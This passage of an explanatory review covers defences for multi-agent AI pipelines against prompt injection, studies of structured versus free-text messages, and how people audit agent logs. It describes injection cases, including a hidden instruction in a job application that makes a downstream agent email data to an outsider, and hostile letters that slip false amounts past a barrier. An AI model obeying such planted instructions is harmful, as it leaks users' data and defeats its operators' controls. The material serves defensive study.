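Jacob and colleagues tested a single fixed attack on each agent, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The design matters more, because it gives the attacker's words no path to the acting component. The shopping and calendar agents lost nothing, because two scores or a list of time slots contain nearly everything the task needs. The bug fixer lost 23 points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the natural-language context in real bug reports that a list of line numbers leaves out.

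The barrier blocks instructions, but false information can still get through. A reviewer can still get a bad product a 10 by praising it, and a letter can still lead the intake component to send a false amount of 5,000. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their definition of prompt injection, which is reasonable for a security paper, but an insurer would probably care just as much about a false amount as about an injected instruction.

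### Writing the plan before opening the letter

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lets untrusted text of any length travel through an agent but keeps it away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to message Bob about a meeting. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the messages in a channel, asks a second model to extract Bob's address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan. The second model reads the messages but has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees. A hostile message in the channel can change the address in the variable, but it can't add a step to the plan.

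To protect the address as well, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, then applies the builder's rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid messages to any address from an untrusted source, but this would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's address comes from the channel.

Because the plan exists before anything happens, other programs can analyse it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate it into a finite set of states and run a model checker, a program that explores every path through those states. Their rules cover whole runs. In a security team, for instance, no agent may cut a computer off from the network without approval, and any incident ticket an agent opens must eventually close. CaMeL alone would discover a missing approval only on reaching the step that needed it, perhaps after a long investigation. The model checker finds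 it before the run and returns the path that breaks the rule, which the planning model uses to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops by assuming they can stop or continue at any point, so it rejects some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks still handle facts that emerge only during the run, such as who may read a particular document.

A fixed plan can still contain branches, and untrusted text can influence which branch the interpreter takes. If the insurer's plan is "pay if the papers are complete, otherwise send the claim to a clerk", a letter that causes the second model to wrongly classify the papers as complete gets its author paid.

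### Safe components in an unsafe pipeline

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its protection can disappear when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained a hidden instruction. The orchestrator's planning model never saw the instruction, but its program sent a notification agent the prose request "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary, which included the instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so its planning model took the hidden instruction as an order and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

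Every boundary in this system would pass a type check, since one side sends text and the other accepts text. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general version for any system in which agents call other agents and at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agents are flexible enough to pass on what a tool returned, some request will lead one of them to put untrusted text into another's instructions. Protecting each agent separately can't prevent this.

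The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One is an instruction in prose, and the other is a set of named values that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction contains anything returned by a tool. The parts differ in where their content comes from, and either may contain text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each, in simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems. With no defence, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL on each agent, 0.2% succeeded, all of them involving untrusted text that had crossed into another agent's instructions. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded. Most of the undefended successes came from two older models, GPT-4.1, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 24.6% did. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with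 no defence. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

Their proof covers systems arranged as a tree, where each agent takes requests from only one other. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks the origin of values correctly, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss cases where untrusted data affects a value only by determining a choice. Multi-CaMeL inherits that gap.

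### The tasks these defences give up

Some users want an agent to do what a document tells it. "Pay the bill in this file" is an ordinary request, and the file is exactly the kind of text these defences distrust. Costa and colleagues measured the cost with FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text in variables. Its rules block important actions when untrusted text has influenced the decision to take them. They ran it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks to match:

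| AgentDojo setting | Tasks done, unprotected | Tasks done, FIDES with its rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

No attack succeeded against FIDES with the rules on. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to block. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues left their ranking of types out of these runs because few tasks needed it, so the figures don't show how many more tasks FIDES could complete with narrow types.

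The rules in use also affect how many tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules on, and it completed 18 of 48 runs. Their own agent, which also enforces rules on the flow of information, completed roughly twice as many. Better models seem to help too. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average across their five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' scores by less than one additional point.

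A better model won't remove the difficulty of planning before seeing any replies. In some of the maintenance runs, an agent couldn't find data for the dates requested and returned data for nearby dates instead. The plan carried on because the planning model had written it before seeing the reply. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, faced a harder version of this problem with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where nobody can list in advance every window that might appear. They had the planning model write many alternative branches into the plan, which recovered some of the lost performance. But hostile content on the screen might influence which branch the agent takes, so they needed further defences.

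*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed plan and the typed barrier and limits only the length of messages. One agent reads the untrusted text and sends short prose hints to a second agent, which does the work. On bug fixing with GPT-5.2, hints of up to 100 characters let the protected agent fix 62.5% of bugs, about the same as the 61.2% for an unprotected one. A version with no hints fixed none. Jacob and colleagues' typed barrier lowered performance by 23 points on similar tasks with the same model, although the agents and the selection of bugs differed. Across limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints made the *Twin Agent* system both more useful and easier to attack.

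The 100-character limit applies to each hint, and the first agent can send one at every step, so the total over a run can be much larger. A short hint can also be harmful, whereas a number from 0 to 10 is more or less harmless. Hu and colleagues rely on the difficulty of writing a very short attack that also gets past a detector, and they say they have no formal guarantee. No attack from a fixed set succeeded, but 11 of the 232 attacks (4.7%) they designed with the defence in mind did. They reran those 11 cases five times each and saw no further successes, so the defence's failures look random. An insurer that opens thousands of letters would still have to expect some attacks to succeed.

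## Do typed messages make a pipeline work better or worse?

A schema that makes a pipeline easier to check can also make its components perform worse. Language models learned mostly from ordinary text, and producing a valid record while working out its contents is more work than simply answering. But when components pass free text, a fact may change slightly each time one of them rewrites it, which fixed fields might prevent.

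The experiments seem to contradict each other, largely because they test different jobs. In some, a component has to solve a problem and write the answer into a schema, as the insurer's assessor does when it decides what the company owes, while in others it only has to pass on facts that another component found. In both cases the model's strength usually matters more than the format.

### Solving a problem inside a schema

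The worry about schemas goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time on reasoning and classification. The models answered in prose, in a format such as JSON that the prompt asked for, and in JSON mode, a kind of constrained decoding that guarantees valid JSON. Accuracy on the reasoning problems usually fell as the format rules got stricter. On school arithmetic, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in prose, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, and 49.3% when the prompt set out a JSON schema with fields for the reasoning and the answer.

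Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time. A model can't revise what it has already written, so reasoning that follows an answer can't improve it.

Suppose the insurer's assessor has to start from 1,800, subtract the customer's excess of 250, and pay 80% of the rest because the floor was old. In prose, it would write 1,550 and then 1,240, and writing the first number would help it reach the second. If the record starts with a field called amount_owed, it has to produce 1,240 without writing 1,550 first.

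Some of the measured loss had little to do with reasoning. With a JSON schema, Claude 3 Haiku's score on the same arithmetic fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but a parser couldn't read 60% of its JSON answers, which probably explains much of the fall. On classification, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was much better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses in JSON mode, presumably because the format limited it to the permitted answers. The insurer's category field, which has three options, is also a classification task.

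Tam and colleagues also let the model answer in prose and then asked it to convert the answer into the format. This scored almost the same as prose alone.

### Is the prompt or the decoder to blame?

Many researchers blamed constrained decoding for these losses, on the theory that blocking a model's preferred tokens makes its answers worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested that theory by giving models the same formatting instructions with and without constrained decoding. It used four formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. Six of the ten models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and the other four were available only as a paid service.

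For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy occurred even without constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant change in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and the format instructions alone produced it in 36 of the 39. The instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free prose.

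Models seem to write out less of their reasoning when they have to format it. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, though this is only a correlation. In one extreme case, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the decoder forced it to write XML, another notation for labelled fields. It filled the answer field with sentences such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," so the XML was valid but contained no answer. The same model lost nothing in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output covered mainly JSON.

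Two remedies recovered most of the loss. One was Tam and colleagues' two-step method, which raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The other was extended thinking, in which the model writes out its working before it starts the visible answer. It helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11, but didn't help with writing tasks. Both work because the answer is already in the text by the time the model reaches the answer field, so filling in the field is close to copying.

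The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens. In some cases its final answers were better than the free-prose answers they were based on, so the second step may sometimes change the content of an answer as well as its format. An auditor who reads the prose and assumes that the record matches it could be wrong.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average from formatting instructions alone.

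### Small schemas and large ones

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the newer models seemed unaffected by format only because the problems were too easy for them. Fan gave models 100 hard competition problems with three prompts. The first briefly asked the model to think step by step. The second asked for prose covering a long list of things, including the known values, the approach, and a check of each step. The third asked for the same content in a large nested JSON schema. The second prompt makes it possible to separate the effect of the format from the effect of a longer, more detailed request.

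| Correct answers | Short request, prose | Detailed request, prose | Detailed request, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score collapsed mostly because Fan had capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of its JSON answers hit the cap before they finished. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the cap, and raising it barely changed the score (from 34% to 36%), so its low score had another cause. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, field order and types competes with the mathematics, which hurts performance when a model has little capacity to spare.

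Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in JSON. This is compatible with Fan's result, because their mathematics schema had only two fields, for reasoning and answer. When Fan tried a schema with one reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in prose in the same batch of runs. It also scored 86.0% with a medium schema, but only 55.3% with the large one. Schema size therefore explains more of the disagreement than problem difficulty does.

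Leaving out the reasoning field was worse for some models. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in prose, 17.0% with a schema that held only the answer, and 58.7% once the schema had a place for reasoning. The equivalent in a pipeline is a forced tool call, a setting that requires the model to reply by calling a tool. Under this setting, GPT-4o-mini wrote out no reasoning and its score fell from 60% to 10%. Builders often use forced calls because they guarantee a typed message, but on a hard task they can greatly lower the score.

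Letting the models reason before filling in the schema recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Raising the token cap helped Haiku more.

Two of Fan's results for strong models are less firm. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from a mathematics competition, but the drop could be chance, since it solved 10 problems only in prose and 3 only in JSON. With extended thinking, its JSON score rose to 94.7%. Sonnet scored 93% with the large schema in one batch of runs, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Even so, a builder would get worse results with the large schema, and a schema that works today may stop working without any change to the pipeline.

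### When blocking tokens helps

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, constrained decoding can't make a model's final answer less accurate. Suppose the intake model has read the letter and is about to write the amount. It would write 1800 with probability 0.5, some other whole number with probability 0.3, and a phrase such as "about 1,800" with probability 0.2. The schema blocks the phrase, and the model chooses from the remaining options, which have a total probability of 0.8. The probability of 1800 therefore rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625.

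For an answer of several tokens, the same thing happens at each step:

P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the schema allows at step t, given that the model has written the right answer so far. No Zₜ can be more than 1, so the division can't lower the probability of the right answer. The probability of a wrong whole number also rises, from 0.3 to 0.375, because the constraint only removes answers of the wrong form.

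The proof holds only if the model has finished reasoning without the constraint and the right answer fits the schema. In the kitchen-floor claim, the right answer is "unknown", which the insurer's schema doesn't allow, so constrained decoding would force the model to write a number.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, distinguishing rules about form from rules about which answers are possible. In the last-letter task, for example, four words must give exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose and then gave its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% both without constraints and when the decoder enforced only the JSON, but 71.0% when the decoder also required four letters. In one case the model worked out the letters a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "aady".

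Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding, while Lee and colleagues found a small average loss. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues tried to recover an answer even from malformed output, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it broke the format, including correct JSON wrapped in the code marks that chat models often add. Under that rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school arithmetic in JSON without constraints and 86.7% with them. A pipeline that rejects malformed messages is closer to the stricter rule, though one that can retry or strip off the code marks would lose much less accuracy.

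The work also supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning inside JSON can reduce accuracy, especially for small models. With constraints on, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 63.4% on school arithmetic when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 75.8% when it reasoned in prose and switched to JSON for the answer. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.9% and 91.4%, respectively.

The wording of a fixed list also matters. In a small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but had the decoder allow only substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". Four models lost between 6 and 9 points, even though the substitutes mean the same thing, so builders should use identical options in the schema and the prompt.

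### Differences between models

Research on a wider range of tasks also mostly suggests that no format is best in general. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, used causal inference (statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences) and, by Fan's account, found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. That fits Fan's finding that format made no statistically significant difference on easy problems. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, by Schall and de Melo, found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, and frequently hurt models trained further to follow instructions. *Lost in Formatting*, by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, studied models fine-tuned to extract information from documents. It reports that changing only the output format sometimes shifted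 scores by more than 40%, and that no format was consistently best.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared tool calls in ordinary language with structured calls in 14 models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL got no structured calls right, mostly because they couldn't produce valid JSON, but got 39.4% and 33.8% right in ordinary language. GPT-5 did about equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with structured calls, so a builder who changes the model may also have to reconsider the interface.

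### Twelve facts, six hops

A component that only relays a message doesn't need to work anything out, but it can drop or alter a fact, and the next component has no way to notice. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how much information is lost this way and whether the message format affects the loss.

Zeng generated short work briefs, each with twelve facts, such as who owns a task, how many days remain, which port a program uses, and what must happen first. A model rewrote the brief in full, and each later call to the same model saw only the previous version and rewrote it again, for six hops. Zeng tested five formats: free prose; prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes exact; JSON with six fixed keys; "triples", which are lines with a subject, a relation and an object; and plain lines that each pair a label with a value. To score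 a message, a strong model answered twelve questions from it, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

The strong relay model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still had at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops in every format. Most of the small loss occurred at the first rewriting, except in free prose, which lost facts very slowly throughout. Zeng also had the model at each hop decide which item was most urgent before passing the brief on. The messages grew by 24 to 53%, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

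The weak relay, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, lost far more. Zeng checked its messages in a second way as well, by counting how many facts still appeared in their original wording:

| Weak model: facts still in their original wording | After 1 hop | After 6 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to keep every fact exact | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON with six fixed keys | 84.2% | 80.0% |
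| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Label-and-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% |

JSON lost more facts than the instructed prose at the first hop but fewer after that. On the question-answering score, it kept 80.0% of the facts after the first hop, 16 points fewer than the instructed prose, but lost only 4.7 points over the next five hops, compared with 14.5 for the instructed prose and 21.8 for free prose. Fixed keys may help because each fact has a set place, which leaves the model less to decide when it rewrites the message. Structure alone isn't enough, since triples drifted as badly as free prose. Only 1% of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, so format errors don't explain its lost facts, and a validator would have passed nearly all the damaged messages.

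With weak models, the instructed prose was still 6.3 points ahead of JSON on the question-answering score after six hops, though that gap could be chance. Someone who reads only the last column might miss this difference and conclude that the two are equally good. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake the prose at the ninth or tenth hop if the same losses continued, but few pipelines are that long.

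### A wrong name travels too

A stable format also preserves mistakes. In the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a false name after the third hop, then ran the rest of each chain both with and without the change. The false name was still present at the sixth hop in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format (97% for JSON). In the unchanged runs, the true name survived about as often. No format repaired the error, and the error did not detectably damage the other eleven facts in any format.

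As Zeng says, no format could have corrected the error about the owner, because nothing else in the message showed who the owner really was. The test doesn't cover errors that contradict something else in the message, such as a total that doesn't match the individual costs.

The study's design favours schemas because its six keys, which include people, quantities, constraints and prohibitions, match the kinds of fact that Zeng put into the briefs. The insurer's three-field schema doesn't fit its content as well. At the first hop it would lose the remark that the amount is a guess, then carry 1800 unchanged to the end. Zeng also instructed every hop to keep everything, whereas real components summarise, select and draw conclusions. Zeng cites other work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that this happens when the stages transform the content or the relay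 is weak.

### Tokens

In this test, the strong model's prose kept 100% of the facts in messages averaging 143 tokens when a one-line instruction told it to be precise, while JSON written to a schema kept 99.8% in messages averaging 194. The prose was much cheaper than the difference in length suggests, because the model also used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to produce the JSON.

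*LDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between agents, found the opposite. Its typed messages took 765 tokens, against 1,215 for raw text, with no significant difference in quality. The typed version replaced wordy requests with short fields for the kind of task, the instruction and the expected output. Wrapping the same wordy text in JSON saved only 7%. So a schema saves tokens if it makes the sender write less, and adds them if it only puts brackets and labels around the same content. In the same experiments, the agent that combined the answers did not make significantly different decisions when it was told how confident each sender was.

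Several compact notations try to remove JSON's brackets and labels. *Notation Matters* (2026) found that one of them, TOON, used up to 18% fewer tokens than JSON but lowered accuracy by about 9 points. In longer exchanges, misread messages led to extra rounds that made the losses worse. The effect of another notation, TRON, ranged from a 3-point gain in accuracy to a 14-point loss, depending on the model.

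### Agents that need each other's keys

In Zeng's chains, the model always had exact instructions for handling a message. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests whether agents can also get a message to the right place. Each of 25 agents has an encrypted text and a key that opens another agent's text. Agents can write only to their neighbours, so each must send its text through others to the agent with the right key and wait for the decrypted version to come back. In the typed mode, a message must request a decryption, return one, or forward a text. In the other mode, agents can write anything.

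Kostromin and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models on four network layouts, three times each. Free text raised the average success rate for seven models and lowered it for four. These five show the range:

| Agents that recovered their text, average of four layouts | Typed messages | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.5% | 97.3% |
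| Gemma 4 31B | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The small models gained only on the layouts where every key was two steps away. In those layouts, one plain-language sentence can tell the neighbour everything it needs to do, including where to send the reply. On a ring, where the text must pass through many agents, the 9-billion-parameter model failed completely in both modes. The results also varied widely between runs, and three runs are too few to reliably detect differences of a few points.

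Neither format reliably reduced the number of messages. On a chain of agents, GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 typed messages but only 573 in free text. The typed count was about twice the minimum because 45% of the messages were duplicates. Qwen3.6-27B sent 549 typed messages and 1,156 in free text. Kostromin and colleagues think wordy requests led agents to ask for confirmation.

Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss failed almost everywhere in both modes because they couldn't send several messages at once and dropped requests when more than one arrived. Changing the form of the messages would not have fixed either problem.

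### The prompt is part of the comparison

Most of these experiments wrote one prompt for each format, or a few variants, and compared the scores. This puts schemas at a disadvantage if builders are better at prompting for prose. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) provides a check on this by comparing performance before and after an automatic optimiser, either GEPA or MIPRO, rewrote each agent's instructions. The agents worked in teams to answer questions using several Wikipedia passages or to write code. They exchanged free text, messages with a few set headings, or JSON with fixed options for most entries.

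| Average score over eight set-ups | Before tuning | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Set headings | 18.6% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| JSON | 17.9% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

Before tuning, JSON scored lowest. After GEPA it was about level with free text, and after MIPRO it was 2.8 points ahead. Bai and Shi conclude that a shared structure lets improvements in one agent carry through to the others. That may be right, but part of JSON's gain with GEPA only made up for its lower starting score. Much of its lead with MIPRO comes from one set-up, in which the score rose from 28% to 48%. Nearly all the differences come from the Wikipedia questions, since the format hardly affected the code scores. Still, the comparison suggests that if a builder briefly tries a schema and the score drops, the cause may be the prompt as well as the schema.

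### Weak and strong models

With a strong model, format will usually have little effect on accuracy, so the insurer can choose an interface based on what it lets programs check. The evidence is reasonably good for relaying facts and for small JSON schemas, but weaker for large schemas on difficult problems, where Fan's repeated Sonnet runs give reason for caution. None of the experiments tested the strongest models now available. Those models would probably lose less accuracy, but companies also give them harder problems.

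A few easy practices should help any model. The schema should be short, and any reasoning should come before the fields that depend on it, either in its own field or in separate text. An insurer that wants to force a tool call for reliability should do so only after the model has had a chance to reason.

The format matters a good deal with a weak model. If the model has to solve something, it should reason in prose and then fill in the record under constrained decoding, with the rules about possible answers included. If it has to pass on facts, the easiest improvement is to tell it to keep every one. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the record once and letting weak models relay it in JSON. This follows from the results, but none of these studies tried it.

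The insurer may be able to avoid most of the relaying. Zeng's models had to retype all twelve facts at every hop and could lose one each time. If the intake message is a record, ordinary software can copy the policy number and the amount from it directly to the payments component. The assessor's model then has to write only its own decisions.

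## How well do people understand a pipeline by reading its text?

The insurer's free-text intake message is 27 words long. A clerk reading at 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed, finishes it in about seven seconds and knows that the invoice is missing a page. Advocates of free text have this kind of reading in mind. Even *Beyond tokens* (2026), which is mostly about agents that exchange internal states instead of words, calls this readability a "decisive advantage" of natural language.

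But the record of a whole run is much longer than one message. Its reader has to find the sentence that matters among thousands and notice if it is wrong. Several research groups have tested how well people do this, mostly with records of agents that write software or browse the web.

### Sixty-two hours of reading

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, give averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run for coding agents, depending on the agent. A token is worth about 0.75 English words, so the reading time is:

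minutes = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 240

That comes to 72 minutes for the shortest average and about 62 hours for the longest.

The longer figure is an overestimate of what a person would have to read. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 120 runs of three agents that repair software. It counted every token the model processed, including the full prompt at each step, which often repeats much of the agent's history. The runs averaged about 24 steps. If each step added 1,000 new tokens and the agent resent everything before it, the model would process 300,000 tokens, only 24,000 of them new. A person who read each passage once would need 75 minutes instead of nearly 16 hours. That is still a lot for a single run, and much of the text is code and program output, which few people read as fast as prose.

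Records from teams of agents that talk to each other are shorter, but still long. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents that answers questions by searching the web and writing code. When asked how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season, the agents exchanged 71 messages and got the answer wrong. Each message was a typed object with a labelled sender and recipient, but most of the content was text.

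| Record | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's intake message | 27 | 7 seconds |
| The baseball question, 71 messages | 6,368 | 27 minutes |
| A second question, 90 messages | 7,230 | 30 minutes |
| Coding agent with the shortest average run | 17,250 | 72 minutes |
| Coding agent with the longest average run | 900,000 (with repeats) | 62 hours |

Epperson and colleagues gave six people experienced with language models 15 minutes on each of the two web runs. The participants read for about 10 minutes before trying any change. At 240 words a minute, they would have covered roughly a third of either record, so they were probably skimming. They still found real faults. In the baseball run, for example, they found that the orchestrator had sent the web agent to a table of statistics without telling it to sort the table, and that the agents tended to fall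 back on a famous player from that team.

These readers had a large advantage over an auditor who opens the trace of the kitchen-floor claim without knowing whether it contains a fault. Epperson and colleagues had given them both the correct answer and the agents' wrong one, so they knew that there was a fault and roughly what it had led to.

Most people don't read everything because there is too much of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rough judgement, not full review. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents work for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. Most spent between half an hour and three hours making sense of a run, and all said it was hard to work out what the agent had decided and why.

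### Scores on ordinary logs

Four studies from 2026 measured how well people understood agent runs when they used either an ordinary log or a display the researchers had built. In each, people answered questions about the runs. Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper, a debugger for coding agents. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested VibeTrace, a diagram of an agent's actions. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested an automatic report on why a coding agent failed.

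| Study and task | People | Correct, ordinary log | Correct, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: look up facts about a run | 8 | 80% | 93% |
| Yan and colleagues: multiple-choice questions | 20 | 76% | 95% |
| Hutter and Pradel: questions about a run | 12 | 64% | 67% |
| Hutter and Pradel: find the bug | 11 | 17% | 60% |
| Joshi: find the root cause, technical staff | 10 | 42% | 89% |
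| Joshi: find the root cause, non-technical staff | 10 | 18% | 76% |

Results for ordinary logs range from 17% to 80%, and the difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the range. Zhao and colleagues mostly asked people to look things up, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, and told them where in the display to look. People still took an average of 145 seconds per answer with the ordinary log and 90 with the new dashboard. Part of the gap in accuracy between the log and the dashboard comes from one very low score with the log.

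Yan and colleagues used ten excerpts from real coding sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each. Every participant saw five excerpts in the coding agent's own terminal log and five as a diagram, in which each action is a node and failed actions are red. They answered in 44.0 seconds on average with the diagram and 99.7 seconds with the log. The study is well balanced, since each excerpt appeared in both forms to different people. But because these were excerpts, nobody had to search a long run for the relevant part, and some correct answers will be guesses.

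Finding a cause is harder. Hutter and Pradel split 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups, one using AgentStepper and the other reading the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. Everyone first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about an agent that got stuck repeating the same edit while adding a feature to a personal finance program. The groups scored almost the same, 64% and 67% (the paper calls these means in one place and medians in another). Scores varied widely within each group, and people who knew more about agents generally did better.

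Participants then had 12 minutes for each of two failed runs to find the bug in the software around the model. On each run, one of the six people using raw logs found it, compared with three of the five using AgentStepper, after Hutter and Pradel had excluded a participant who already knew the agents. They report both differences as statistically significant. But the groups were small, and an exact test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AgentStepper's favour about one time in five on each run.

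In one of the two bugs, the agent kept proposing changes to a program, and the tool meant to apply them returned a success message, but the changes never reached the files. Readers of the log saw the success message, which hid the failure. AgentStepper also displays the files after each step, so its users could see that nothing had changed.

### A report that names the cause

Joshi's study shows the largest gains, but it is the weakest of the four. It used failures from a coding agent working on short programming problems. Half of the 20 participants were software developers, and the rest worked in jobs such as product management and design. Each participant saw one failure as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation they got from a general chatbot of their choice, and one as Joshi's own report. The report has a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and a list of suggested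 fixes.

| Root cause correctly identified | Raw trace | Chatbot's explanation | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical staff | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The reports also cut the average time needed to understand a trace, from 8.4 minutes with the raw trace to 3.0 for developers and from 12.8 to 4.2 for the others.

Participants could score well by repeating the root cause given in the report, so the 89% mainly measures whether people can read a diagnosis, while the 42% measures whether they can make one. The reports can also be wrong. The language model that categorised failures for them agreed with a person's judgement in 26 of 32 cases, and Joshi doesn't report separately how readers did when it was mistaken. Each participant saw only one failure in each form, so one easy or hard failure could change the results considerably. Some of the paper's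 figures also conflict, such as the 43.8% of failures it attributes to planning in one place and the one planning failure in 32 listed in its table.

The raw-trace results are still useful as a rough guide, because the non-technical staff are the closest of any participants in these studies to an outside auditor who doesn't build software. Fewer than one in five of them could say from the raw trace why the agent had failed. A chatbot's explanation, which is also free text, raised that figure to about half (middle column). A short account written for a reader therefore seems to work far better than the full record of what the components wrote for each other.

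### More confident, no more accurate

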